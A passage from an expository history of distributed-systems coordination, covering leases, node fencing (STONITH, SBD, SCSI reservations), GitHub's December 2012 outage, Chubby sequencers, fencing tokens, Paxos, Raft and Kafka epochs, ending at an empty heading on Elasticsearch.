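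This works only if the program measures elapsed time. Many programs instead read the date and time from the wall clock, which an administrator or a synchronisation program can change. Setting the holder's clock back has the same effect as slowing it down, and setting the granter's clock forward the same effect as speeding it up. Trencséni audited Keyspace and ScalienDB, two databases he had helped to write more than a decade earlier, and found that both used the wall clock for every lease timer. Keyspace was exposed to both errors, while ScalienDB corrected backward jumps but not forward ones. The operating systems they ran on already offered clocks that never jump.

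Gray and Cheriton argued that clock failures are much rarer than crashes or lost messages, and that systems can detect clock failures quickly by putting timestamps in lease messages. They offered no measurements for this.

### When the granter restarts

A server that crashes may lose its record of the leases it has granted while clients still hold them. If it accepted a write immediately after restarting, it could violate one of those leases. Gray and Cheriton's solution is for the server to store on disk only the longest lease term it has granted. After a restart, it delays all writes for that long, by which time every old lease has expired. It could instead keep a full record of its leases on disk and delay fewer writes, but they doubted that this was worth the extra disk traffic. Gray adds that the time the server takes to restart counts towards the wait. If restarting takes at least 30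 seconds and the longest lease was 10 seconds, the server need not delay writes at all.

A single granter is still a weak point. If B grants A's lease and then crashes, A can't renew it and has to stop, even though A is healthy. PaxosLease, which Trencséni and two colleagues published in 2012, instead requires a majority of a group of servers to grant each lease. A server that has granted a lease refuses other nodes until that lease expires. Any two majorities share at least one server, so no second node can obtain the lease before then. According to Trencséni, Google's lock service Chubby had already made it standard practice to combine leases with majority votes.

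PaxosLease servers keep leases only in memory, so a restarted server ignores all lease messages for at least as long as a holder may act, plus the allowance for drift. Trencséni tested this rule with a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events in a small version of the system. When the wait was one time unit shorter than the rule requires, the checker found an order that produced two holders.

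The checker also found errors in the 2012 design. One was that the original pseudocode started a candidate's timer only after a majority had promised to consider its request. Two candidates could collect promises from the same two servers, which could then crash, forget the promises and wait out the full quarantine. Both candidates would then start their timers, and each would get its lease, because the servers would replace the first candidate's lease with the second's. In the corrected protocol, the timer starts with the request, and a server never replaces another owner's unexpired lease.

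Such errors are not unusual. Davis and colleagues report that HashiCorp's version of Raft can return out-of-date data because a new leader may not know of the previous leader's lease, and that etcd's version miscalculates when leases end. Users reported the first fault in 2016 and the second in 2024, and both were still open when Davis and colleagues wrote.

### Storage Tank: a lease designed for partitions

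In V, the server that grants the leases also stores the files, so a workstation that loses contact with the server can't change any files and can at worst read an old copy. A and B are more dangerous, because they can reach S even when they can't reach each other. IBM's Storage Tank file system had the same layout. Its computers read and wrote shared disks directly over one network and obtained locks from a lock server over another. If the second network failed, a computer could still write to the disks, but the lock server couldn't ask it to give up its locks.

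*Safe Caching in a Distributed File System for Network Attached Storage* (Burns, Rees and Long, 2000) describes a lease designed for this failure. A single lease covers all the locks a computer holds from the lock server. Each message that the server acknowledges renews the lease, counted from when the computer sent the message. The server keeps no record of leases during normal operation. If a computer fails to answer a message, the server starts a timer of τ(1 + δ), where τ is the lease term and δ is the largest difference in speed between the two clocks. When the timer runs out, the server may give the computer's locks to others.

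The holder uses the end of its term to finish its work. Suppose τ is 10 seconds, δ is 1%, and A holds a lock that B wants. The schedule could look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A sends a message, which the lock server acknowledges; the link between them then fails |
| 4 s | The lock server gets no answer from A and starts a timer of 10.1 s |
| 5 s | A has had no further acknowledgement and begins sending renewal requests |
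| 7 s | A refuses new file operations and finishes those in progress |
| 8 s | A writes all unsaved changes to the disks |
| 10 s | A's lease ends |
| 14.1 s | The lock server gives A's lock to B |

The lock server has to count from 4 seconds because it doesn't know when A's lease began, so B waits about four seconds longer than necessary. If the link recovers at 6 seconds, the lock server sends A a refusal instead of renewing its lease, because A has missed a message and its copies may be out of date. A then goes straight to finishing its work and saving its changes.

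Because ordinary messages renew the lease, a short term adds little network traffic. In *An Analytical Study of Opportunistic Lease Renewal* (2001), Burns, Rees and Long used a mathematical model of a single computer to calculate that, if lease messages may take up 1% of network traffic, renewing this way allows a term 50 times shorter. This could cut terms from tens of seconds to less than one second. As of the 2000 paper, they had not yet tested the design on a prototype.

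All of these designs assume that the holder checks its clock and stops in time. A can still write to S after its lease expires, though it no longer has the right to. If A checks its lease at 9.8 seconds, stalls for five seconds and then writes, S will carry out the write, even though B may be in charge by then. Trencséni lists this among the limits of PaxosLease, and engineers have argued since 2016 about how far to rely on clocks when a program can pause like this. A write that leaves A in time but reaches S late causes the same problem.

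Burns and colleagues assumed that hardware clocks keep running even when software fails, but they did not trust a slow computer to send all its commands in time. So when the lock server takes away a computer's locks, it also has the disks refuse that computer's commands. They had rejected this block as a complete solution because a computer cut off from the disks loses any changes still in its memory, and its programs may keep reading old copies without any error. The lease gives a healthy computer time to save its work and stop, and the block stops commands from one that is too slow to do so.

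## 1998–2012: Switching the other node off

Storage Tank could block a slow computer at the disks because a separate lock server gave the order. A pair of ordinary machines, A and B, has no third party to do this, and with only two votes neither can hold a majority alone. The builders of two-node Linux clusters in the late 1990s therefore needed another way for B to be sure that A had stopped. They let B stop A by force, usually by cutting its power, before taking over. Engineers call this node fencing, or STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". Fencing in general means any measure that makes a stale holder's actions ineffective without its cooperation. A stale holder is a node that still acts on a right that has ended.

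### A node that wakes up and writes

Bottomley (2004), in *Implementing Clusters for High Availability*, describes a particularly insidious case in which A hangs instead of crashing, with changes in memory that it has not written to the shared disk. B receives no messages from A, takes over and starts changing the same files. Then A recovers and immediately writes out its old changes. Lon describes the same sequence in *Fencing?*, a post to a mailing list about Linux clusters, and concludes that the file system is probably corrupt by then. According to the post, any fencing method will do as long as it guarantees that A's late write cannot complete.

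### Linux-HA and the name STONITH

Alan Robertson, then at Bell Labs, started the Linux-HA ("high availability") project in 1998. The date comes from Alteeve's history *High-Availability Clustering in the Open Source Ecosystem*, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. The project's main program, Heartbeat, could at first manage services on only two nodes.

Much of Heartbeat's design aimed to make false alarms rare. *Linux-HA Heartbeat System Design* (Robertson, 2000) describes how the program sent every message over every available connection, including serial cables that ran directly between the machines. Heartbeat also reported a broken backup connection while the main one still worked. Otherwise someone could unplug the backup cable, and nobody would notice until the main connection failed a month or two later.

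Extra cables make silence rarer, but B still has to act when the other node goes silent. Robertson says that members of the project's mailing list called the remedy STONITH, but he doesn't name the term's inventor. Closson's *Oracle Clusterware and Fencing…Again?* traces a variant, STOMITH, with "machine" in place of "node", to academia. This is plausible, since Lundell's 2001 e-mail *Linux Cluster using shared scsi* links STOMITH to the documentation of GFS, a shared file system that began at the University of Minnesota.

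Robertson also wrote a tool, *stonith*, to switch the other node off. Its Debian manual page describes the idea as pulling the plug on the other machine and calls it "simple and reliable, albeit admittedly brutal". Alteeve reports that Mission Critical Linux adapted STONITH for its two-node product in 2000, and that Red Hat later turned that product into its first cluster manager.

### Cutting the power

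The plainest method uses a power switch, a strip of sockets that accepts commands over a network or a serial cable:

1. B has received no heartbeat from A for five seconds.
2. B connects to the power switch and orders it to turn off A's socket.
3. The switch cuts the power and reports the result.
4. B takes control of the shared disk and starts A's services.
5. The switch may turn the socket on again, and A restarts with an empty memory.

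Confirmation that A has stopped comes from the switch and requires nothing from A. Novell's *Configuring STONITH* contrasts this with a "poison pill", a message telling a node to shut itself down. A hung node may never act on that message. For the same reason, Red Hat's *Fencing*, part of the manual for the cluster manager Pacemaker, rules out devices that log in to the failed node and ask it to shut down.

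The report that a node has been shut down should also come from a machine that stays running. SUSE's *Fencing and STONITH* explains that a node resetting itself can't report the outcome afterwards, so it would have to report success in advance. If the reset then failed, the rest of the cluster would treat a running node as dead. By convention, therefore, the fencing program on each node will not shut down its own machine.

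Many servers contain a management board, a small separate computer that can switch the server off by remote command. Using the board costs nothing extra if the server already has one, but it usually shares the server's power supply. If A loses power, its board does too, and B gets no answer from it. B can't tell whether A has lost power or the network connection has broken, so it can't take over. Red Hat therefore requires each node to have at least one fencing device with a separate power supply.

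Cutting the power also does nothing about a write that is already on its way to S.

### Closing the storage to A

B can instead leave A running and cut it off from the data, for example by ordering a switch in the storage network to disconnect A. The switch's reply confirms that A can no longer reach the disks. But A can still cause problems elsewhere. Red Hat warns that if both nodes claim the same network address, customers' messages go to one or the other at random. A stays cut off until an administrator investigates, restarts it and, with some devices, explicitly restores its access.

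Some disks can enforce the block themselves, using a feature of the SCSI disk standard called persistent reservations. Red Hat's *Configuring Fencing using SCSI Persistent Reservations* describes the procedure. Each node registers its own key with every shared disk. One node then places a "Write Exclusive, Registrants Only" reservation, which makes the disk accept writes only from nodes with a registered key. When A stops responding, another node removes A's key from every disk.

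Here the confirmation is that the disks have deleted A's key. This doesn't show whether A has stopped, but it does show that A's writes will fail, which is all B needs. Deleting the key also blocks delayed writes that reach the disk afterward, which cutting the power does not.

Bottomley, whose employer sold a cluster product that used SCSI reservations, thought this approach better suited to clusters that don't vote. In such a cluster each node tries to take ownership of the disk, and only one can succeed, even if the nodes can't communicate. The last surviving node can carry on alone, which a majority rule would forbid. But the storage must support the feature, and Bottomley notes that it isn't available if each node has its own copy of the data.

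Users argued about the two approaches on the Linux-cluster mailing list. In the thread *qdisk WITHOUT fencing*, one participant summed up reservations as "This is ours and we protect it", and power fencing as going out to shoot every suspect and refusing to return until they were all shot. The participant wanted excluded nodes to reboot themselves and the disks to refuse any node that didn't belong. Another participant objected that a crashed node can't be expected to work well enough to reboot itself.

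### A timer and a message on a shared disk

A watchdog partly addresses that objection. It is a timer, usually built into the server's hardware, that resets the machine unless a program keeps restarting the countdown. If the operating system freezes, the program can't restart the countdown, so the machine resets.

Linux clusters combine a watchdog with a shared disk in a program called SBD. On the disk, each node has a slot for messages. SBD on node A keeps reading A's slot, and every successful read restarts A's countdown. To fence A, B writes a reset message into that slot. The manual page Ubuntu's *sbd* shows a typical configuration with a watchdog timeout of 15 seconds and a wait of 30 seconds, which gives this schedule:

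| Time | If A can read the disk | If A has frozen or lost the disk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | B writes "reset" into A's slot | B writes "reset" into A's slot |
| About 1 s | A reads the message and resets itself | A's countdown continues |
| About 15 s | A is already down or restarting | The watchdog resets A |
| 30 s | B takes over | B takes over |

B gets no report that A has stopped, so it waits 30 seconds, twice the watchdog timeout, by which time A must have reset one way or the other. This works like a lease, except that it doesn't rely on A's program to stop in time, because the whole machine resets, including any stalled program.

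This depends on a reliable timer. Linux also offers a software watchdog, but ClusterLabs' *Using SBD With Pacemaker* calls it unreliable for fencing because it needs a working operating system. If there is only one shared disk, losing it can make every node reset itself, unless the nodes can still detect that they form a healthy majority. The manual recommends three disks on independent storage systems, since SBD needs to read only two of them.

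A cluster can also use watchdogs without a shared disk. The watchdog resets a node that loses quorum, and the other nodes wait longer than the watchdog timeout before taking over. ClusterLabs says this requires true quorum, meaning at least three nodes or an outside vote, so it does not work for two nodes on their own.

Oracle's database clusters relied for years on a weaker form of self-shutdown, in which the cluster software told a faulty node to reboot itself. Closson, who worked for a company selling cluster software, mocked this as "Ask The Other Node To Reboot Itself". He pointed out that a server with no memory left may be unable to run the reboot command. There was little evidence of actual harm, though, and when someone on an Oracle mailing list asked whether anyone had seen data corruption from this cause, nobody replied. In 2011 Closson noted that Oracle had added support for management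 boards.

### No takeover until fencing succeeds

With all these methods, B must not touch A's work until it has confirmation. According to Red Hat's *Fencing Overview*, when the lock manager and the shared file system GFS2 are notified that a node has failed, they suspend activity until fencing has succeeded. The lock manager then releases the failed node's locks, and GFS2 repairs the file system from that node's log of recent changes.

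A healthy node cannot take over until fencing succeeds. SUSE describes a node that loses power together with its management board. The cluster tries indefinitely to fence that node, and all other operations on the cluster's services wait. The data stays safe, but customers get no service even though a healthy machine is available.

In *Power based fencing in cluster causes single point of failure*, Biggar (2007), a cluster user, described a fencing device whose failure also brings down the node it controls, so the surviving nodes can't take over. Another user recommended either a second fencing device or a quorum disk. Biggar doubted that the quorum disk would help, because he couldn't see how the cluster could restart the services without successful fencing and still prevent split-brain. His doubt was justified, because a vote can decide that B should lead but doesn't stop A. A second device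 solves the problem if it has its own power supply.

An operator can also break the deadlock. SUSE's software includes a plug-in called "meatware", which asks a person to check that the node is down and confirm it with a command. The cluster treats the confirmation as successful fencing, so a mistaken one can cause split-brain.

Red Hat and SUSE both strongly advise against running a cluster without fencing, though administrators are sometimes tempted to turn it off. SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* still requires fencing on every cluster as a condition of support. By default, a SUSE cluster with no fencing device does not start any services.

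### When the order cannot get through

Bottomley's main objection to power fencing was that the failure that separates the nodes is also likely to cut them off from the power switch. B would then be unable to power off A when it needed to. Red Hat's answer is that fencing devices must not rely on the cluster's network. This makes a simultaneous failure less likely but requires extra equipment, and a fault in the building's wiring could still break both networks.

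Storage-based fencing avoids the problem in another way because, as Bottomley points out, a node that can reach the data can also reach the lock on it. If B can't reach the disks to remove A's key, it can't use A's data either, so it has no reason to take over.

### When both nodes shoot

If only the link between A and B fails and both can still reach the power switch by an independent path, each node is healthy but gets no response from the other, so it orders the other's power cut. If both orders go through, both machines go down. According to SUSE's *Preventing a Fence Race in Split Brain (COROSYNC,PACEMAKER)*, the data stays intact but the cluster loses all its services.

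The usual remedy is to delay one of the shutdown orders. SUSE's example uses a random delay of up to 20 seconds. If each node picks its delay at random from that range and a shutdown takes two seconds to take effect, both nodes go down when their delays differ by less than two seconds, which happens with probability 1 − (18/20)² = 0.19. A fixed delay of five seconds for B alone removes the risk, provided that A's order takes effect within that time. But B then also waits five seconds longer when A really has crashed.

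A fixed delay decides in advance which node wins, and it may be the wrong one. If A has lost its connection to customers as well as to B, it can still switch off the healthy B. SUSE concedes that a cluster without a quorum cannot work out which node should be fenced. Newer software can at least give a head start to the node running the most services, using a setting described in LINBIT's *two node pacemaker cluster behavior*.

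The fenced node may also fence the other one after it restarts. When A shuts B down, B usually reboots. If the link is still broken, B again receives nothing from A, and by default a starting cluster fences any node whose state it can't determine. B therefore shuts A down and takes over, A reboots and shuts B down, and this can continue until someone repairs the link.

With three or more nodes, a quorum rule prevents both problems. Red Hat says that a group may generally fence others only if it has a quorum, so a node with one vote out of three can't fence the others, before or after a reboot. Two nodes without an outside vote have to switch this rule off, since otherwise neither could fence the other. They can instead leave the fenced node powered off, or use SBD's start mode that keeps a fenced node out of the cluster until an administrator clears its message slot. Either option ends the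 cycle, but the surviving node then runs without a standby until someone intervenes.

### GitHub, December 2012

GitHub had several of these problems at once on 22 December 2012. It stored its customers' files on pairs of servers, one active and one on standby, and the active server copied every change to its partner. The standby was supposed to cut the active server's power before taking over. The two servers in each pair sat in different racks, so their heartbeats crossed the data centre's network.

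According to GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012), the trouble began with a software update to a pair of central network switches. After the update caused 20 to 30 minutes of instability, engineers disabled half of the links and kept the site running. The switch vendor began collecting diagnostic data at 12:15 Pacific time and, as the last step, stopped a control program on one of the switches.

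The other switch then stopped receiving heartbeats, but the links between the two stayed up. After five seconds, it treated its partner as still running in an inconsistent state and fell back to working as a standalone switch. This forced the network to rebuild its connections and blocked traffic between the racks for about a minute and a half. If the links had gone down, the switch would have waited two seconds and taken over smoothly.

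That was longer than the file servers' heartbeat timeouts. Many servers sent commands to cut their partners' power and tried to take over, but the broken network failed to deliver some of the commands. When the network recovered, both servers in some pairs expected to be active, so they raced to shut each other down and both ended up off. Google's *Managing Critical State* describes a service with the same weakness.

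Restarting the servers was slow because the order mattered. In each pair, the server that had been active before the failure had the newest data and had to become active again. GitHub's central logs usually showed which one it was. When they didn't, engineers had to start one server without its file service and read its local logs. GitHub first watched the network for about half an hour to make sure it was stable and then kept the site offline until every pair was working. The recovery took more than five hours, and the site returned at 20:23, about eight hours after the vendor had started its diagnostics.

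GitHub's account mentions no damaged files. Most pairs would probably have kept one server running if the orders had travelled over a separate network and one server in each pair had been given a head start. GitHub said the servers' reliance on the shared network for cluster messages was a known problem that it was working with its hosting provider to fix. It also decided to suspend automatic failover before any future change to the network switches, however minor.

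## 2006–2014: Locks that carry a number

Disks with SCSI reservations can reject even the writes that A sent before B took over. Google's engineers got similar protection from ordinary servers by numbering each grant of a lock. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, describes the same problem of late writes. A program holding a lock sends a request and then fails, and the request arrives after another program has acquired the lock and changed the data.

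### A service that grants locks

Chubby is a replicated service that grants locks to other programs. An installation usually has five servers, and at least three must be running for it to work. Programs that could lead all request the same named lock, and the one that gets it leads while the others stand by. The Google File System and the database Bigtable both chose their leaders this way. Before Chubby, most of Google's systems used improvised methods to elect a leader if duplicated work did no harm, and relied on a human operator if correctness was essential.

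A lock service also solves the problem A and B had with only two votes. Chubby's servers now vote instead, so either node can lead while the other is down.

Google had a library that developers could use to run their own elections, but Burrows argues that a lock is easier to add to an existing program and that programmers find locks familiar. He adds that programmers who think they know how to use locks are usually wrong about distributed systems, because few consider what happens when one machine fails and the others don't.

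Chubby's locks were for roles that a program might hold for hours or days. In one typical installation, programs held about 1,000 exclusive locks. About 31 in every million requests were to acquire a lock, which is one every 16 to 32 seconds at 1,000 to 2,000 requests a second.

### The sequencer

Chubby keeps a generation number for each lock and raises it whenever the lock goes from free to held. The holder can ask for a sequencer, a string that contains the lock's name, its mode and its generation number. The mode is exclusive if only one program may hold the lock, or shared if several may hold it for reading. The sequencer then travels as follows:

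1. A acquires the lock and gets a sequencer from Chubby.
2. A attaches the sequencer to every request that the lock is meant to protect, such as a write to a file server.
3. The file server checks that the sequencer is still valid and that its mode allows the operation. If not, it refuses the request.

The file server can check whether a sequencer is valid in two ways. If it has its own connection to Chubby, it can compare the sequencer with its cached copy of the lock's state. As in Gray and Cheriton's scheme, a change to that state waits until no client can still use an old copy, so the file server can learn of a new holder before that holder sends it anything. A file server without a connection to Chubby compares the sequencer with the most recent one it has received. This is simpler, but the server learns of a new holder only from that holder's requests.

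Burrows also describes a minimal way to add a leader to an existing system. A program becomes leader by acquiring a lock, and with each write it sends one extra integer, which counts how many times the lock has been acquired. An extra if-statement on the file server rejects any write whose number is lower than the current one. Kleppmann (2016) calls such a number a fencing token.

In the running example, S stores h, the highest token it has received. When a request with token t arrives, S refuses it if t < h. Otherwise S sets h to t and carries out the request. S has to do this as one step, so that no other request can come in between. It also has to keep h on disk, because a restart that set h back to zero would let an old leader write again.

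### Tokens 33 and 34

Kleppmann's example uses the tokens 33 and 34. Applied to the stock record, with A leading under a lease from the lock service, it looks like this:

| Time | Event | Highest token received by S | Stock in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A leads with token 33 and has already written under it | 33 | 100 |
| 4 s | A reads the stock for an order of 30, then stalls | 33 | 100 |
| 10 s | A's lease expires; the lock service grants the lock to B with token 34 | 33 | 100 |
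| 11 s | B reads the stock and sends token 34 with the request | 34 | 100 |
| 12 s | B writes 100 − 50 with token 34 | 34 | 50 |
| 15 s | A wakes up and writes 100 − 30 with token 33; S refuses | 34 | 50 |

The record is correct as long as A confirms an order only after S has accepted the write. A's customer gets an error and can place the order again with B. S needs no clock and no way to detect whether A is alive. The result would be the same if A had sent its write at 4 seconds and the network had delivered it at 15.

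The etcd database includes a demonstration of this failure and its fix. One program acts as the client whose lease has expired, and another acts as the store that checks version numbers.

### Before S has received 34

The lock service raises the number at 10 seconds, but S does not receive the new number until B sends it with a request. Suppose B reads the stock at 11 seconds without sending its token, and A wakes up half a second later. The highest token S has received is still 33, so it accepts A's write, and the stock becomes 70. B then subtracts its sale from the 100 it read earlier and writes 50. Customers have bought 80 units, but the recorded stock has fallen by only 50. The same error would occur with no lock, even though S followed its rule.

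B therefore has to send S token 34 before it relies on anything it reads. The read request can carry the token, as long as S stores the new number before it answers. If A's write arrives before B's read, S accepts the write, and B reads 70 and correctly writes 20. If A's write arrives later, S refuses it. The lock service's grant entitles B to lead, but B can't be sure that A's writes will fail until S answers.

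The blog post *Locks, leases, fencing tokens, FizzBee!* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) describes a test of fencing tokens with a model checker. Two processes compete for a lock that expires, and a process may start its protected work only if its token is higher than any the resource has received. The checker found a case in which both worked at the same time, because the process with the lower token had reached the resource first and was still busy when the other arrived. The blogger had missed this when reading Kleppmann's article years earlier, and Kleppmann agreed that tokens do not prevent it.

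A reader objected in the comments that the resource still carries out the leaders' requests in the right order. The blogger replied that mutual exclusion means no overlap in time, whatever the order. Correct ordering is enough for S, because S carries out each write as a single step. But if A needs ten writes to finish a job and B takes over after the fifth, S will reject the other five, and B has to find the half-finished job and complete or undo it.

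### When a holder is unsure of its lock

A client program keeps its Chubby locks through a session, which is a lease on everything it holds. Chubby's master, the one server in the group that handles requests, extends the session by 12 seconds at a time by default, or by up to about 60 when it is overloaded. The client also keeps its own countdown, set to end sooner than the master's. If that countdown ends before a renewal arrives, the client can't tell whether it still has its locks, and its session is said to be "in jeopardy".

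The Chubby library inside the client then empties its cache, blocks the program's calls to Chubby and sends the program a "jeopardy" event so that it can pause its work. The library keeps trying to reach a master for a grace period, 45 seconds by default. If it succeeds and the session has survived, it sends a "safe" event, and the program resumes, still holding its locks. Otherwise it tells the program that the session has expired.

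The grace period lets sessions survive a change of master. The master holds a lease of a few seconds from a majority of the servers, which lets it answer reads alone. If it crashes, the other servers elect a new one once the lease runs out. Burrows mentions two elections that took 4 and 6 seconds and says that some took as long as 30. The timers for client sessions stop while there is no master, and the new master extends every session to the longest lease its predecessor could have granted. Burrows counted 61 outages in a total of 700 days of operation across several installations, and 52 of them lasted less than 30 seconds.

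As with any lease, this doesn't help if the program stalls or a write is already on the network.

For servers that can't check sequencers, Chubby offers a lock-delay. If a holder releases a lock normally, another program can take it at once, but if the holder fails or loses contact, Chubby keeps the lock from everyone else for a period the holder chose in advance, up to one minute. Most late requests will have arrived by then. The one-minute limit stops a faulty client from making a resource unavailable for long.

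Burrows calls the lock-delay imperfect. With Chubby's default 12-second session and the longest lock-delay of 60 seconds, a program that fails right after sending a request loses its lock for good after at most about 72 seconds. A request delayed for 90 seconds, as in GitHub's network failure of December 2012, would arrive after the next holder had started work.

### Advisory and mandatory locks

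Chubby's locks are advisory. A lock on a file conflicts only with other attempts to acquire the same lock, so a program can read or write the file without holding the lock. A mandatory lock would make the file inaccessible to everyone except the holder.

Burrows gives three reasons for this choice. Chubby's locks often protect data that belongs to other services, and enforcing them properly would have required extensive changes to those services. Administrators sometimes need to inspect or repair a locked file, and Google didn't want to make them shut down the application first. Google's developers also already wrote checks such as "lock X is held" into their programs. Burrows thought mandatory locks would add little to these checks, since a buggy or malicious program has many ways to corrupt data when nobody holds a lock.

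The argument about developers' checks applies to programming errors but not to late requests, because the lock changes hands after A's check has passed. Sequencers cover late requests, but only at services that have added the check for them. Burrows acknowledges that adding it takes time, and offers the lock-delay for the meantime.

### Ballot numbers in Paxos

Numbered leadership is older than Chubby. It is central to Paxos, a protocol that Leslie Lamport published in 1998 for getting a group of servers to agree on a value. The numbers in it are usually called ballot numbers, though Lamport (2001), in *Paxos Made Simple*, calls them proposal numbers. Different nodes draw them from separate sets, so no two proposals ever have the same number. A node gets a value chosen in two phases:

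1. It picks a number n and sends it to the servers. A server that has not yet answered a higher number promises to accept no more proposals below n. It also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if any.
2. Once a majority has promised, the node asks those servers to accept a value under the number n. If any of them reported an earlier proposal, the node must use the value from the highest-numbered one. Otherwise it may choose freely. A server accepts unless it has since answered a higher number.

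The group has chosen a value once a majority has accepted the same proposal.

Suppose S consists of three servers, X, Y and Z. A has promises for 33 and asks the servers to record a stock of 70, but the request reaches only X. B then starts phase 1 with 34. If X and Y answer, X reports A's proposal, and B has to complete A's write of 70 before it can write its own value. If Y and Z answer, neither has accepted anything, so B may propose 50. A's request may still reach Y and Z later, but both have promised to refuse 33, so that request can never get a majority.

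The promise does the same job as S's answer to B's first read. B can easily learn what a server has accepted so far, but it can't predict what the server will accept next, so Lamport makes the server rule out older numbers before B chooses a value. A server has to write its promise to disk before sending it. If a restart erased Y's promise, Y could accept A's 70 after Y and Z had accepted B's 50, and the group would have chosen both.

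The numbers don't guarantee progress. A can respond to B's 34 by starting again with 35, B can follow with 36, and this may continue forever without any value being chosen. Lamport's solution is to elect one node to make all the proposals. The election can rely on timeouts because a mistaken election only causes delay, as in Raft.

### Terms in Raft

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, which divides time into numbered terms that each begin with an election. A server votes at most once in a term, so a term can have at most one leader. Leaders and candidates put their term on every request. A server with a higher term refuses the request and sends back its own term, and an outdated leader steps down when it receives that higher term.

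In Raft, the servers that vote also store the data, so they can start rejecting A's writes during the election, whereas S did so only after B presented 34. Each server that votes for B in term 34 also moves to that term and stops accepting entries from A in term 33. With five servers, B needs at least three votes to lead, which leaves at most two servers that would still accept A's entries, and A needs three to make an entry final. The voters also refuse any candidate whose log is less up to date than their own, so the winner already has every entry that an earlier leader made final.

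Reads need separate precautions, because a leader could answer them from its own copy without contacting any other node. O'Toole (2024), in *Is this type of read really linearizable?*, quotes these precautions from a longer version of the Raft paper. A new leader first commits an empty entry, which establishes which earlier entries are final. Before answering a read, it exchanges heartbeats with a majority of nodes to make sure no other leader has replaced it.

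Chubby protects its own master in a similar way. Each new master picks a new client epoch number, which identifies its period of leadership. Clients must include this number in every call, and the master rejects calls with an older one. This keeps it from acting on an old packet meant for its predecessor, even if both ran on the same machine.

### Epochs in Kafka

Apache Kafka, a widely used system for storing streams of messages, later applied the idea to producers, the programs that write to it. A producer that seems dead may be replaced while it is still running. Kafka's developers call the old one a zombie. *KIP-98*, by Gustafson, Junqueira and colleagues, sets out the design that Kafka adopted. A producer keeps the same identifier when it restarts. When a new instance starts with that identifier, a coordinator raises the producer's epoch, and Kafka's servers then refuse the old instance's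 messages. The coordinator also completes or cancels any transaction (a group of messages) that the old instance left unfinished. The new instance can't start sending until both steps are done.

An epoch tells instances apart but not messages from the same instance, so Kafka also numbers the messages. Its servers accept only the next number in sequence, and treat a lower number as a duplicate and a higher one as a sign of lost messages.

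This still left a gap, because servers accepted any marker whose epoch was equal to or higher than the current one. The coordinator sends these markers to each server involved when a transaction ends, to commit or cancel the transaction's messages. Apache Kafka's *KIP-890 Transactions Server Side Defense* describes the problem. Suppose a producer with epoch 7 finishes one transaction and starts another. If a delayed copy of the first marker then arrives, also with epoch 7, the server accepts it and ends the second transaction too early. The fix was to raise the epoch for every transaction.

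Apache Kafka's *KIP-1228* completes the repair by having servers accept a marker only if its epoch is strictly higher than the current one. The first transaction's marker now carries epoch 8, which becomes the epoch of the second transaction. If a late copy of that marker arrives during the second transaction, the server rejects it because its epoch is no longer higher than the current one. The second transaction's own marker carries epoch 9, so the server accepts it.

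The store S can't adopt the strict rule, because A has to write many times with token 33. Suppose A writes 70, gets no answer and sends it again, and S accepts the second copy. A then handles an order for 10 units and writes 60. If the first copy of 70 arrives now, S accepts it, because S has received no token higher than 33. To reject the late copy, S needs a second number that changes with every write. Engineers have argued since 2016 about whether a store that can check such numbers needs a lock at all.

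### Where a number gives no protection

A token protects a resource only if the resource can store one number and compare it with another. A team can add this check to its own file server, but rarely to a supplier's ordering system. It could put a token-checking program in front of the supplier's system, but the program's requests can also be delayed, and the supplier will accept them whenever they arrive.

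Tokens also don't make changes to several resources atomic, so some changes can take effect while others don't. Suppose A is moving 30 units from the stock record in S to another record in a second store, T. With token 33, it subtracts 30 in S and then stalls. B takes over and presents token 34 to both stores. When A wakes up and tries to add 30 in T, T rejects the write. Both stores have followed the rule, but 30 units have disappeared from the records.

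Kafka also needs its coordinator for this reason. According to Gustafson and colleagues, the coordinator records every partition, or section of a stream, that a transaction writes to, and then places the commit or cancel marker in each. Readers can be set to receive only committed messages, but then they have to wait for open transactions. If a producer stalls mid-transaction, the coordinator cancels the transaction after 60 seconds by default, so that readers don't wait much longer than that.

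Some actions go through a system that doesn't compare tokens, such as a mail server. If A stalls just before sending a customer an email, B may send the same email, and the customer gets a second copy when A resumes. A could check with S that 33 is still the highest token before sending, but it could stall again after the check and still send a duplicate.

With physical equipment, checking the token at the start of a command may not be enough. The controller of a motorised valve could store the highest token it has seen and refuse A's commands once B has sent token 34. But if A has already told the valve to open and the movement takes 20 seconds, the valve may still be moving when B's first command arrives. The controller then has to stop the valve or let it finish moving before it obeys B.

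## 2012–2020: What partitions did to working systems

By 2012 majority votes, leases, forced shutdown and numbered locks were all available, but engineers disagreed about how necessary they were. Some thought partitions hardly ever happened. In 2010 Shay Banon, the main author of the search engine Elasticsearch, wrote that partitions within one data centre "very rarely happen", and that Elasticsearch would cope if a partition cut off a single machine. The engineer Kyle Kingsbury quotes the message on his blog, Aphyr. Others trusted spare equipment and extra copies of the data to absorb the damage.

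### How often networks fail

There was little evidence either way, because companies rarely published details of their network failures. *The Network is Reliable* (Bailis and Kingsbury, 2014) collected what was available, from studies of large networks to anecdotes on mailing lists. In Microsoft's data centres, an average of 5.2 network devices and 40.8 links failed each day. The median repair took about five minutes and the longest took a week. Backup equipment improved median traffic by only 43%. California's education network had more than 500 partitions in five years.

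These figures cover whole networks. California's network had more than 200 routers, so if its partitions were spread evenly, each router had about one every two years. Even that rate matters for a pair like A and B, which may run for years, because a single bad takeover can damage their data.

Some of the failures caused split-brain. A network fault in Amazon's cloud separated the leader of a three-node MongoDB database from the other two nodes, one of which became the new leader. When the old leader rejoined two hours later, it undid everything written to the new one. In a two-node Elasticsearch cluster, both nodes became leader in about one in ten startups, because their first messages took longer than the three seconds allowed.

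A majority rule didn't always help. In September 2012, three months before GitHub's file servers shut each other down, a crash in GitHub's cluster software split three database nodes into a pair and a single node. An earlier version of the survey, by Bailis and Kingsbury, reports that the single node became leader with out-of-date data, although GitHub had configured the cluster to require a majority. The resulting inconsistencies put some private repositories on the wrong users' dashboards.

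Bailis and Kingsbury call much of this evidence anecdotal. Because they collected failures, it can't show how many networks run without trouble. Engineers at large financial firms told them that their networks, on which the firms had spent heavily, rarely if ever partitioned.

### Two leaders in Elasticsearch

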